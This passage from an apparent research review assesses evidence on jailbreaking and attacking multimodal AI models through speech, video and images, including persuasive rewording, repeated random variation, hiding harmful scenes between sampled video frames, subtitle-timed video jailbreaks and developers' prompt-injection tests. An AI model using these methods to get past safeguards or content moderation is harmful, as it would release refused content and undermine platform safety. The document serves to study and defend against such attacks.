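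Chen, Song and colleagues reran the method on open end-to-end models, where it was the weakest of four attacks on all but one model. But clear speech can stay intelligible through a loudspeaker without special preparation, and the method worked almost as often over the air as by file upload. The computed attacks were much less successful over the air.

Huang and colleagues automated this kind of persuasion and combined it with everyday sound effects. Their program places a harmful request among innocent questions in a fictional setting and reads the passage aloud with a speech synthesiser. It then tries shorter, longer or reworded versions, adds background noise or echoes, or changes the speed, and keeps the changes that work. The attacker needs repeated access to the target but not its weights. The study used 8,820 audio inputs for 21 harmful requests on six systems, which would be 70 per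 request on each system if spread evenly.

These are some of the success rates by file upload, in per cent:

| Input | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Whisper and Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak wording, no added sound effect | 22.4 | 13.6 | 30.7 |
| Plain request with background noise | 33.8 | 41.4 | 37.1 |
| Wording revised over several rounds, with background noise | 74.3 | 76.2 | 77.6 |
| Full method | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.4 |

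Huang and colleagues conclude that the combination of wording and sound effects makes the attack work. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sound effects, because the attack in the third row also goes through several rounds of rewording and keeps the best round. They didn't test the revised wording in clean speech.

The last column suggests that wording accounted for most of the rise in the success rate. It shows a cascaded system, in which the recogniser Whisper passes a transcript to Qwen2, so the noise could affect the language model only by changing the transcript. The success rate still rose by 53 percentage points from the first row to the last, compared with 59 on GPT-4o and 67 on Gemini, whose designs may be different.

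The over-the-air test used 21 harmful requests, and the researchers submitted each sample 25 times. An iPhone played the recordings to a laptop 1.5 metres away in a quiet room. The success rate on GPT-4o was 81.2% according to the paper's text and 82.7% according to a figure caption. Either way, playback made almost no difference, as one would expect if the words mattered most. Gemini's rate fell only from 80.7% to 75.2%.

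The high rates may partly reflect how Huang and colleagues chose and scored the requests. In their tests, GPT-4o answered plain requests with background noise 33.8% of the time. In Peng and colleagues' tests, which used 246 requests, GPT-4o-Audio complied with only 3.3% of plain spoken requests and was also robust to simple changes such as added noise. Some of Huang's prompts are about how characters in a film might commit a crime, and an answer may break the study's rules without giving much practical help.

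### Repeated random variation

Best-of-N Jailbreaking, which Hughes, Price and colleagues published in 2024, describes an attack that submits many random variations of a request until one works. The audio version changes properties such as speed and background noise. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or any knowledge of the system, but may need to send many queries.

In their rerun, Peng and colleagues made up to 600 variations of each spoken request. The attack succeeded on an average of 54.2% of requests across 12 models, including GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 21.5% when they asked once without variation. Successful attacks took 57.7 attempts on average.

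The variations may help less than this increase suggests. By the formula given earlier for repeated tries, an attack that succeeds on only 0.13% of tries has a 54.2% chance of succeeding at least once in 600 independent tries. Models often choose their words partly at random, so playing the same recording 600 times would also produce some successes. The average results don't include that comparison, so they don't show how much of the increase comes from changing the sound and how much from trying many times.

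Two other benchmarks from 2025 test changes to the sound. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of adversarial recordings and a toolkit for altering them without losing their meaning. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provides an editing toolbox and reports that guiding the edits with queries to the model makes the threat stronger. This finding supports the general idea behind Best-of-N, although it is not a rerun of the same attack.

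### The JALMBench comparison

JALMBench provides the broadest set of reruns, with eight attacks on the same 246 requests. The table gives average success rates across the 12 models, in per cent. For several attacks with more than one version, including the persuasive rewordings, success on any version counts:

| Attack | Versions per request | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 1 | 21.5 |
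| Nested fictional story | 1 | 21.8 |
| Examples of harmful answers placed first | 3 | 22.8 |
| Unrestricted role for the model | 1 | 42.3 |
| Simple audio edits | 18 | 45.4 |
| Best-of-N | 600 | 54.2 |
| Request split between typed text and speech | 1 | 88.9 |
| Persuasive rewordings | 40 | 90.4 |
| AdvWave, black-box version | Up to 30 rounds | 96.2 |

The benchmark's best result, AdvWave's 96.2%, came from a version that uses GPT-4o to rewrite the request over as many as 30 rounds, so it is evidence about wording rather than about changes to the audio signal. Peng and colleagues nonetheless class AdvWave as an attack that originates in the audio, and conclude that models are highly vulnerable to direct manipulation of the signal. AdvWave also has a white-box version that does compute noise from a model's gradients, but Peng and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because it performed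 worse.

The comparison also explains an apparent conflict with the finding by Chen, Song and colleagues that text jailbreaks mostly fail when read aloud. Their test included the fictional story and the harmful examples, which barely beat a plain request in JALMBench too. Recordings with three examples lasted about five and a half minutes on average, too long for many models. Persuasive rewordings succeeded far more often, but they had the advantage of 40 attempts, so an average success rate as low as 6% per attempt could produce the same result. The successful attack that splits a request needs both a text box and a microphone, so it wouldn't work on a smart speaker that accepts only speech.

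The voice made little difference. Across male and female voices, three accents, three other speech synthesisers and recordings of six people, the average success rate for plain requests stayed between 21.5% and 24.5%. Peng and colleagues' tests with synthetic speech are therefore a reasonable guide to results with human speech. Changing the language had a larger effect.

The best attacks still succeeded more often than not against existing defences. Checking answers with Llama Guard reduced the average success rate across all the tests from 53.7% to 35.7%, but only from 90.4% to 82.1% for persuasive rewordings. The best system prompt reduced the success rate of persuasive rewordings to 57.2%, but also reduced the accuracy of answers to harmless questions by up to 6.3%.

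Peng and colleagues call attacks with success rates above 60% impractical because they typically take at least 100 seconds. That may be true for hijacking a stranger's conversation, but the delay would hardly discourage a user who has a few hours to try to get an answer the model is supposed to refuse.

### Optimised noise or ordinary speech

Most of the reproduced audio jailbreaks of closed models use ordinary speech. Several groups have made GPT-4o or a Gemini model give forbidden answers using only rewording, repetition and common sound effects. In the best direct test of noise transferred from other models, Chen, Song and colleagues got no harmful answers from GPT-4o-Audio. This matches the evidence on images, where jailbreak pictures computed on open models rarely transferred but readable text often did.

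Three groups have used optimised noise to dictate what open models write, two of them by playing the noise through the air. None of the three made a working assistant delete an appointment or send money. A company that runs a public audio model should still take the attack seriously, especially if the model can use tools.

In the persuasion and repetition tests, the user is the attacker, and the harm depends on what they do with the answer. Noise played near someone else's device could instead harm a person who asked for nothing unusual. But an attacker with a loudspeaker can also play a spoken command, so noise is worth the extra effort only if it works more often or escapes notice. The listening test suggests music and birdsong can hide an instruction from people, but the tests on closed models give little reason to think the hidden instruction would work on those models.

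Apart from developers' own tests, the evidence on commercial voice models is old. The closed models in these studies are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which researchers mostly accessed through APIs. None of the studies measured how voice assistants on sale in 2026 respond to a persuasive speaker or to computed noise.

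## Attacks through video

A one-minute clip at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 frames, but a model usually receives only a few of them. Perturbing the others has no effect. An attacker who wants a scene to go unnoticed may not need to compute a perturbation at all, because the model may not receive any of the frames that show it.

### What the model receives

*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models usually process video. The software picks a small number of frames, often 8, 16 or 32, at equal intervals and encodes each one like a photograph. It then merges neighbouring vectors to save space, for example reducing a 14 by 14 grid to 7 by 7. Some models, such as VideoLLaMA2, also encode the soundtrack, which exposes them to attacks through sound.

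According to Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, other models discard near-duplicate frames or keep the frames that seem most relevant to the question. When a model selects frames by relevance, the attacker can't know which ones it will receive without knowing what the user will ask.

If a model samples 16 of the 1,800 frames in a 60-second clip, an attacker who perturbs one frame at random has a 16/1,800, or 0.9%, chance that the model receives it. To be sure of reaching the model, the attacker must know which frames the model samples or perturb nearly all of them.

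The same gaps can hide a scene. If the 16 frames include the first and last, they are $\Delta = 60/15 = 4$ seconds apart. A scene of $\ell$ seconds, placed at random, falls entirely between two sampled frames with a probability of about

$$1 - \frac{\ell}{\Delta} \quad \text{for } \ell < \Delta$$

The model would therefore miss a two-second scene about half the time, but would receive at least one frame of any scene longer than four seconds. If it took 16 frames from a ten-minute video, the frames would be 40 seconds apart, and it would miss a four-second scene about 90% of the time.

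### Perturbations computed on open models

*FMM-Attack* (2024), an early white-box attack on a video model, perturbed selected frames and made Video-ChatGPT produce garbled text. The paper also reported that the attack transferred to a second open model, VideoChat.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, reran FMM-Attack on four open models and compared it with their own method, I2V-MLLM. They computed I2V-MLLM's perturbations on BLIP-2, a public model that takes only still images, with a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often the models answered questions about the videos correctly, in per cent:

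| Model | Original video | FMM-Attack | I2V-MLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9 | 61.5 | 34.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0 | 49.4 | 29.3 |
| VideoChat | 60.2 | 60.2 | 26.1 |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.8 | 48.4 | 17.1 |

The FMM-Attack videos were computed on Video-LLaMA, so the first three rows test whether the attack transfers to other models. Accuracy did not fall on any of those models. The paper still reports FMM-Attack success rates of 8.7% to 18.8% on them because it counts as a success every question that a model answered correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. Since accuracy did not fall, about as many answers must have changed from wrong to right, which suggests random variation. The rerun therefore found no measurable transfer, although the researchers had little reason to tune a rival's attack.

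I2V-MLLM works better partly because it perturbs more frames. The program computes perturbations for 30% of the frames and copies each one onto the frames that follow. In the example above, copying would increase the number of perturbed frames from about five of the 16 sampled to all 16. It raised the average success rate from 32.7% to 58.0%. The attacker needs only a public image model, but the goal is modest, since any wrong answer counts as a success. The researchers tested no commercial model, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests independently.

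In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent perturbed videos to the commercial models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 through their APIs. Optimising thousands of frames one by one would take too long, so they trained a network to perturb each frame in a single pass, keeping changes within 16/255. They used a small open model as the surrogate and measured how far each target's score fell on a test of video understanding.

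The main result is an average improvement of 22.8% over the best earlier attack, across the two commercial models and five open ones. That figure compares attacks, so it doesn't show how often the perturbation made GPT-4.1 answer wrongly. AnyAttack, one of the earlier attacks, was also at a disadvantage because its published network steers a model towards a chosen picture, and the researchers had to give it random targets.

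No other group seems to have published a replication of CAVALRY-V, although its developers say they have released the trained network. The evidence on photographs makes the general effect plausible, because video models encode frames as images. It is still unknown whether perturbed video misleads the commercial models of 2026, or how much of the effect remains after a service recompresses an uploaded video.

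Some researchers want to use such perturbations for protection. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) describes a way for owners to stop automated systems from annotating their videos. One version uses the CroPA method described earlier. With this version, Video-LLaMA gave an empty answer every time it was asked "What is this video about?", the question used to compute the perturbation, and 68% of the time when it was asked to describe the video in detail.

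### Scenes that go unreported

A platform might use a video model to check uploads for violence, and a viewer might rely on a summary to warn of it. Cao and colleagues tested whether an uploader could get harmful scenes past such a model with ordinary video editing. They inserted clips into 200 harmless videos in three ways and asked five open models whether each video contained the harmful material. These are the average shares of "no" answers, in per cent:

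| How the clip appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen for four seconds | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| In a corner throughout, at a fifth of the width and height | 98 | 87 | 76 |
| Over the whole picture throughout, at half opacity | 93 | 82 | 93 |

The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, test queries or knowledge of how the model samples frames. ShareGPT4Video selects key frames instead of sampling at even intervals, but it still missed at least 95% of the full-screen clips in every category.

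Gaps between frames can't account for all of these failures. By the formula above, a model that takes 16 frames from a two-minute video should receive a frame from about half of the four-second clips, and the corner and overlay clips were present in every frame. Cao and colleagues blame the merging of vectors, which blurs small details, and the language model's tendency to underweight the encoder's output. In support, they found that LLaVA-Video's encoder alone identified harmful videos much more reliably than the complete model did.

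However, the results table has no row for the harmful clips shown by themselves, so some of these models might have answered "no" even to an undisguised violent video. A "yes" was not always a real detection. In one example, a model correctly reported a crime in a video lasting less than two minutes, but placed it at the 59th minute and described a different scene.

Zhu and colleagues also tested eleven defences, ten designed for images and one for video, using five attacks, five open models and the same three kinds of content. In most of the 825 combinations, the model detected the harmful material less than 10% of the time. A filter that cleans the sampled frames can't restore a scene that was never sampled. For harmful clips that appeared in every frame, the researchers removed the merging step and confirmed that it was discarding evidence of the clips. Their study also included PoisonVID,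 an attack that manipulates question-based frame selection to skip the harmful frames.

Three of the paper's seven authors also worked on the 2025 study, so this is a follow-up rather than an independent replication. Neither paper tested a commercial model. Cao and colleagues suggest that Gemini 1.5 Pro has the same weakness because it samples 16 frames per video, but the paper they cite for this dates from 2023, before Google released Gemini 1.5. These studies therefore don't show how often a commercial service would miss such scenes. A service could reduce the risk, at extra cost, by sampling more frames or by checking random frames with an image model.

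### Jailbreaks spread over several frames

For a jailbreak, the attacker wants the model to receive the frames. FigStep, described earlier, puts a forbidden request into a picture as text. In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (CVPR 2026), Wang, He and colleagues tested whether the same request works better as a video. They first made a video by repeating one picture for four frames. In their method, SPTV, each frame contains a different wording of the request, and a program picks frames whose encodings resemble those of harmless requests.

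The attack needs public models to prepare the frames, but not the target's weights. The researchers sent 2,000 requests to each of three open models and, to save money, 160 to each of two commercial ones. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Input | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request with an ordinary picture | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
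| FigStep picture | 31.8 | 25.7 | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| FigStep picture repeated as a video | 34.1 | 29.4 | 28.1 | 15.6 |
| SPTV | 44.1 | 37.1 | 33.8 | 30.0 |

Wang and colleagues' full results only weakly support their conclusion that models are less safe with video than with images. They tested six kinds of picture on five models, showing each picture as a still image and as a video repeating that image. Repetition raised the attack success rate in 15 of the 30 comparisons and lowered it in 13. On Gemini, the rise for FigStep was two requests out of 160.

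SPTV produced larger gains, but it also changed the wording and the typed instruction that accompanied the video. The results table doesn't include the same wordings sent as still pictures, so it can't show how much the video format contributed. The measured gain also depended on which model judged the answers. On Qwen2-VL, SPTV's lead over the repeated FigStep picture was 10.0 percentage points with Llama Guard as the judge and 3.7 with GPT-4o-mini.

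#### What the reruns found

SPTV has had one independent rerun. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TempJail*, tested it on newer commercial models alongside other video jailbreaks. One of these came from *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (2026), and joins several short clips related to the request. The table gives success rates in per cent on two sets of 50 requests, with a slash between the sets:

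| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep, adapted to video | 6 / 4 | 70 / 48 |
| VideoJail | 4 / 4 | 60 / 50 |
| SPTV | 20 / 16 | 58 / 44 |
| Multi-clip video | 18 / 8 | 84 / 64 |
| TempJail, equal timing | 12 / 10 | 78 / 84 |
| TempJail, optimised timing | 70 / 72 | 90 / 94 |

A request counted as a success if any of five replies gave the harmful content, so these rates can't be compared directly with those in the CVPR paper. The rerun shows that SPTV can get forbidden answers from newer commercial models. But the adapted FigStep did slightly better on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the rerun doesn't confirm SPTV's advantage over simpler attacks.

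The results for VideoJail vary even more. In *VideoJail*, Hu, Gu and colleagues reported a 92.13% success rate on Gemini 1.5 Flash with VideoJail-Pro, a version that cuts the content into a jigsaw. Wang and colleagues got 23.1% with the same version on Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 2.1% on the open Qwen2-VL, and suggest that some models can't solve the jigsaw. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) found that VideoJail-Pro had more effect on closed models and the ordinary version more on open ones. The reruns used different models, requests and judges from the original, so they don't show why the rates differ so much.

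TempJail, Zhou and colleagues' own attack, displays a made-up conversation as subtitles leading up to the request, then adjusts how long each subtitle stays on screen. They credit this timing with raising the average success rate on GPT-5 from 11% to 71%. But the program tries up to 30 timings for each request, and repetition alone could explain much of the increase. An 11% chance that at least one of five independent replies succeeds means about 2.3% per reply, and at that rate at least one of 30 tries would succeed about half the time.

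Zhou and colleagues also chose the sampling rate. They gave the model four frames per second of a five-second video, or 20 frames, which was enough to include most of the subtitles. A product that sampled one frame per second would receive about five frames. Nobody outside the group appears to have rerun TempJail, so its success in a finished product is unknown.

### Live video

Most video models answer questions about a complete recording, but an assistant watching through a live camera must respond while events are still unfolding, sometimes without being asked a question (*Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video*, 2026). An attacker in the room can't edit the video or know exactly which frames the assistant will sample, so the attack has to stay in view.

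*VidDoS* (2026) comes closest to this situation. The attacker computes one pattern in advance and can add it to any video stream without recomputing it for each new scene. The pattern is meant to waste the model's time and energy, which could be dangerous if a car depended on the model's answer. The researchers tested it on three video models and three datasets, not by putting a printed pattern in front of a moving car.

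Attackers can also disrupt a model's output by changing the order or timing of a video's frames. In *VideoSTF* (2026), researchers did this until a model began repeating itself, using at most 30 queries per video. The highest success rate was 98%. The attack doesn't require access to the model's weights, but the attacker must be able to edit the video file, which someone standing in front of a camera can't do.

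There seems to be no published test of either attack on a commercial live assistant. Such a test would have to show that the pattern still works through a camera lens, at changing distances and angles, on a model whose weights the attacker can't see.

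## Reports from developers, red teams and incident records

Academic researchers choose their own attack, target and scoring rule, and they tend to publish when the attack works. Developers and professional testers also look for weaknesses in commercial models, and a few organisations record attacks on AI systems that happened outside a laboratory. Their reports usually describe methods in less detail than research papers do, but they are more likely to show whether anyone has used an adversarial image, recording or video to cause harm.

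### Attacks written by hand

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) tested attacks written by people, whereas programs generated many of the attacks described so far. Twenty-six experienced red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts included a picture, and each of these had a text-only counterpart that used the same strategy. Van Doren and Ford sent every prompt to four commercial models through their APIs. Seventeen annotators then rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written them.

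Both researchers work at Appen, a company that supplies AI developers with human-labelled data. In 2026 the Appen team reported a second phase, in which it sent the same prompts to the four models' successors and used a different panel of 12 annotators. The two phases produced 82,256 ratings. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Prompts with a picture | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
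| GPT-4o | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 20 |
| Pixtral 12B | 61 | 63 |
| Pixtral Large | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 47 | 31 |
| Qwen Omni | 35 | 33 |

Across all eight models, the red teamers' text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often than their prompts with pictures, at 35% against 31%. Pictures gave a clear advantage only on Qwen VL Plus, and its successor showed almost no gap. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally vulnerable to both kinds of prompt, mainly because prompts with pictures worked much better on them than on their predecessors.

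The team's results section gives other figures for the first phase, such as 6.7% for GPT-4o on prompts with pictures. The figures in the table fit the counts of individual ratings better. Those counts also suggest that the team treated every rating above 1 as a success. A rating of 2 means "mildly harmful", which the scale defines as having a minor, negligible impact. Leaving out those ratings changes some of the conclusions (all figures are percentages of ratings):

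| Model | Any harm (2 to 5) | Moderate harm or worse (3 to 5) | Stock refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 15.2 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.7 | 5.7 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.1 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62.4 | 53.4 | 2.1 |
| Pixtral Large | 54.9 | 43.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 38.6 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen Omni | 33.9 | 26.9 | 40.0 |

The Appen team concluded that GPT models had become more vulnerable, but GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o by the stricter measure, so the choice of threshold reverses the result. GPT-4o answered most prompts with a stock refusal. GPT-5 almost never did, and annotators judged many of its fuller answers mildly harmful. Annotators disagreed most often over whether to score an answer 1 or 2. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent judgements of harm make safety claims harder to compare.

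The team also attributes the Claude models' low scores to frequent refusals, but its own counts don't support this. GPT-4o and both Qwen models gave stock refusals more often than either Claude model. In most ratings, Claude's answers engaged with the prompt and did no harm.

No annotator appears to have rated both generations, so some of the change between them may reflect differences between annotators. But a stricter second panel can't explain all of the change, because the rates fell for Pixtral and Qwen and rose for GPT and Claude.

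The red teamers used simple pictures. In 211 of the 363 prompts with pictures, they typed the harmful words beside a harmless picture. They put the harmful words inside the picture in 89 and paired a harmful picture with harmless words in 63. Using a statistical model, the team estimated success rates of 26%, 18% and 20% for these methods, respectively, but the estimates are too uncertain to rank the methods reliably. The choice of strategy had a larger effect. Asking the AI model to play a role succeeded an estimated 32% of the time, compared with 7% for telling it to ignore its instructions.

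No prompt contained an optimised perturbation, and the user was always the attacker. The study therefore did not test instructions planted by third parties, but its results suggest that someone who only wants an answer the model is meant to refuse has little reason to try an image first.

### Developers' tests of images and screens

Developers publish some of their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responded safely to disallowed requests that combined text and images. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the one decline, on hateful content, was not statistically significant. The test doesn't show whether someone could make the model misread an image.

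OpenAI reports prompt injection separately. It trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and used the same attacker in its internal tests. In those tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in which the instructions came from third-party content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attack tools, provided an outside test of 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, call software tools or operate a computer. With safeguards on, attacks on Astra succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

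The internal figure is an average per query, while Gray Swan's counts a scenario as breached if any of 15 attempts works. If the attempts were independent, a breach rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts would require an average success rate of at least 0.6% per attempt. That is nearly three times the internal rate of 0.21%, perhaps because Astra had trained against OpenAI's own attacker. OpenAI had acknowledged a similar problem in its card for GPT-5.2. Both injection tests there came from the same data as the training examples, and OpenAI wrote that such tests "overrepresent robustness" because they cover only known attacks.

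Anthropic has published tests of an assistant that works in a web browser. An automated attacker could adapt its approach and had 100 attempts in each environment. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Model alone | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
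| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The improved safeguards made much more difference than the choice of model. But the 1.4% rate seems to refer to individual attempts, and if so, it doesn't show in how many environments a persistent attacker would succeed. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts in each environment would succeed at least once in about three-quarters of them. If the successes were concentrated in a few environments, most of the others would be safe.

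According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts. The graphical test is closer than the coding test to an attack through screenshots.

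Newer models have done much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Ranking Opus 5 above Astra on this basis would be risky, because the two models may have been tested with different attacks and safeguards.

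These results also don't refute the high success rates that Chen and colleagues reported for Repeat-After-Me, which apply to uploaded documents, not web pages. Developers' headline rates tend to combine many kinds of attack. OpenAI's 8.5% covers coding, tools and computer use together, so it doesn't isolate the rate for instructions in images.

Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt. Researchers who test only the API may therefore overstate how easily claude.ai gives harmful answers.

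Developers differ in how much they publish about prompt injection tests. In mid-2026 VentureBeat compared the system and model cards for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini 3 models. Anthropic reported tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, some of them built on a benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI reported a single score from one test, which covered connections to other services. The comparison lists no published injection test for Gemini. Google may have run such tests privately, but outsiders could not compare unpublished results with the academic findings on Gemini.

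None of the developer tests described here is identified as using optimised perturbations, and the vision and robustness sections of the Astra card don't mention such perturbations. A low injection rate therefore gives little information about misperception attacks, which contain no instruction for the model to resist.

### Developers' tests of voice input

Outside testers examined GPT-4o's voice features before OpenAI released them in 2024. According to OpenAI, the testers explored what the model could do and tried to defeat its safeguards, using a version that accepted audio and video and held real-time conversations over several turns.

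ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' published terms, quotes a warning from the same card. OpenAI had seen "anecdotal evidence" that "audio perturbations" made the model less safe. Its examples were poor sound quality, background noise and echoes, which require no computation. Interrupting the model while it spoke, deliberately or not, had a similar effect. The warning included no success rate, so it can't confirm the percentages in academic studies, but it supports their finding that ordinary changes to sound can affect a model's behaviour.

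Interruptions matter more for newer voice products. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) introduces two models that listen continuously, even while they speak, and decide from moment to moment whether to respond. One became the default voice model for paying ChatGPT users and the other for free users. Continuous listening gives a stranger more opportunities to attack by playing audio through a loudspeaker, but the assistant could also treat an unfamiliar voice as background. A useful safety test would have to include sounds that start partway through the assistant's reply.

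### Recorded attacks and demonstrations

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its case studies include both crimes and exercises in which a company's staff or contractors attack its own system.

The most costly case with a visual element was an attack on a tax authority's face recognition system, which MITRE (2023) says caused losses of more than $77 million. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS cases, the criminals generated a video of the victim's face and fed it to the system through an app that imitates a phone's camera. They then used the victim's identity to issue invoices. MITRE calls this an "adversarial attack", but the listed steps include no computed perturbation, and the target was a face recogniser, not a multimodal chat model.

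Three ATLAS exercises came closer to the attacks in academic papers:

- In PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, MITRE's own red team set out to make a commercial face identification service mistake one person for another.
- A red team attacking a Microsoft Azure service computed adversarial data from the target model, then used it successfully on the live system, according to PromptRiskDB.
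- PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion* describes an automated system that kept changing an image in order to make a new Microsoft product misclassify it.

The Azure exercise shows that optimised inputs can work on a live commercial system. But the attackers had the target model and its data, far more than an outsider would have. None of the three exercises is evidence of criminal use.

News coverage can make demonstrations look like incidents. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions nearly invisible commands in screenshots, but its source for this is the demonstration by Brave's researchers described earlier. The headline could lead readers to think that criminals were already hiding instructions in pictures.

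Some real attacks on AI systems don't involve the model. *MITRE ATLAS*, a presentation by Liaghati (2025), gives examples of recent malicious attacks, including some on the systems that host AI. A criminal who can break into a server may gain more from its data than from misleading the model that runs on it.

### What an absence of cases could mean

None of these cases shows a criminal using a perturbed image, recording or video against a multimodal chat model. But ATLAS is too small a collection to show that no such attack has happened. When the security company Trend Micro contributed a case about attacks on cloud systems, it noted that ATLAS had accepted only 31 cases since 2020. Other databases or companies' private files may record such an attack.

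Suppose that perturbed inputs have caused harm $N$ times. Let $q$ be the chance that someone recognises the cause and $s$ the chance that a recognised case reaches a public record. If the cases are independent, the probability that the record contains none of them is

$$P(\text{no recorded case}) = (1-qs)^N$$

If $q$ and $s$ were both one half, ten harmful cases would leave an empty record about 6% of the time. If both were one tenth, even 300 cases would leave an empty record about 5% of the time. Nobody has measured $q$ or $s$, so an empty record alone doesn't show that such attacks are rare.

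Criminals may have no need for perturbations because easier methods work. Attacks may also be happening without anyone being able to recognise them, or existing tools could find them but nobody has looked. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Searching stored files with existing tools | Searching with much better tools | If text attacks become harder |
|---|---|---|---|
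| Easier methods exist | Finds almost nothing | Finds almost nothing | Perturbed files become more common |
| Detection is poor | Finds almost nothing | Finds many cases | No particular change |
| Nobody is looking | Finds many cases | Finds many cases | No particular change |

The most direct evidence supports the first explanation. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' own computers. The attackers used tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, they got past safeguards by dividing a malicious task among several sessions or by claiming to own the systems they were attacking, methods that require only typed text and a plausible story.

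These logs cover people who wanted help from an AI tool. A seller who perturbs a product photograph to mislead other people's shopping assistants might never type a suspicious request, so that kind of attacker might not appear in the logs at all. The logs are therefore better evidence about jailbreaks than about misperception attacks or prompt injection.

Misperception attacks could plausibly go undetected. A shopper who received a bad recommendation would probably assume the model had made an ordinary mistake, and nothing in the conversation would suggest that the picture was the cause. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, two commercial filters passed perturbed versions of pictures they had previously flagged. Prompt injection should be easier to notice when it produces an unwanted payment or email, but someone would still have to trace the action to an image.

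Some evidence also suggests that few people are looking for optimised perturbations. The developers' results discussed here don't measure them, and Zhang and colleagues reported that xAI did not respond when they disclosed theirs. But a company could search its uploads without publishing the results, and a security team has good reason to concentrate on the typed attacks it already knows about. All three explanations can therefore be partly true.

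A company could start to separate the two explanations by having its model describe a sample of stored pictures twice, once as uploaded and once after a light blur. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a blur stopped most attacks on GPT-5.4, so a perturbed picture would often produce two very different descriptions. Blurring also erases small print, which can change the description of an unperturbed picture, so people would have to inspect the pictures whose descriptions differed. If they found many perturbed pictures, the main problem would have been that nobody had looked for them. If they found none, the case that criminals prefer easier methods would be stronger, though criminals might still be using perturbations that survive blurring.

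## How the evidence compares with classic computer vision

Researchers attacked image classifiers for about ten years before they turned to multimodal chat models in 2023. A classifier only chooses a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign", from a fixed list, so it is easy to tell when an attack has worked. Researchers have also tested the older attacks more extensively outside the laboratory, including on commercially available cars, where most of the attacks failed.

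### From pixels to printed objects

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make a network mislabel it. They computed the change by searching for the one that most increased the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures from the same collection, the first sign that such attacks transfer between networks.

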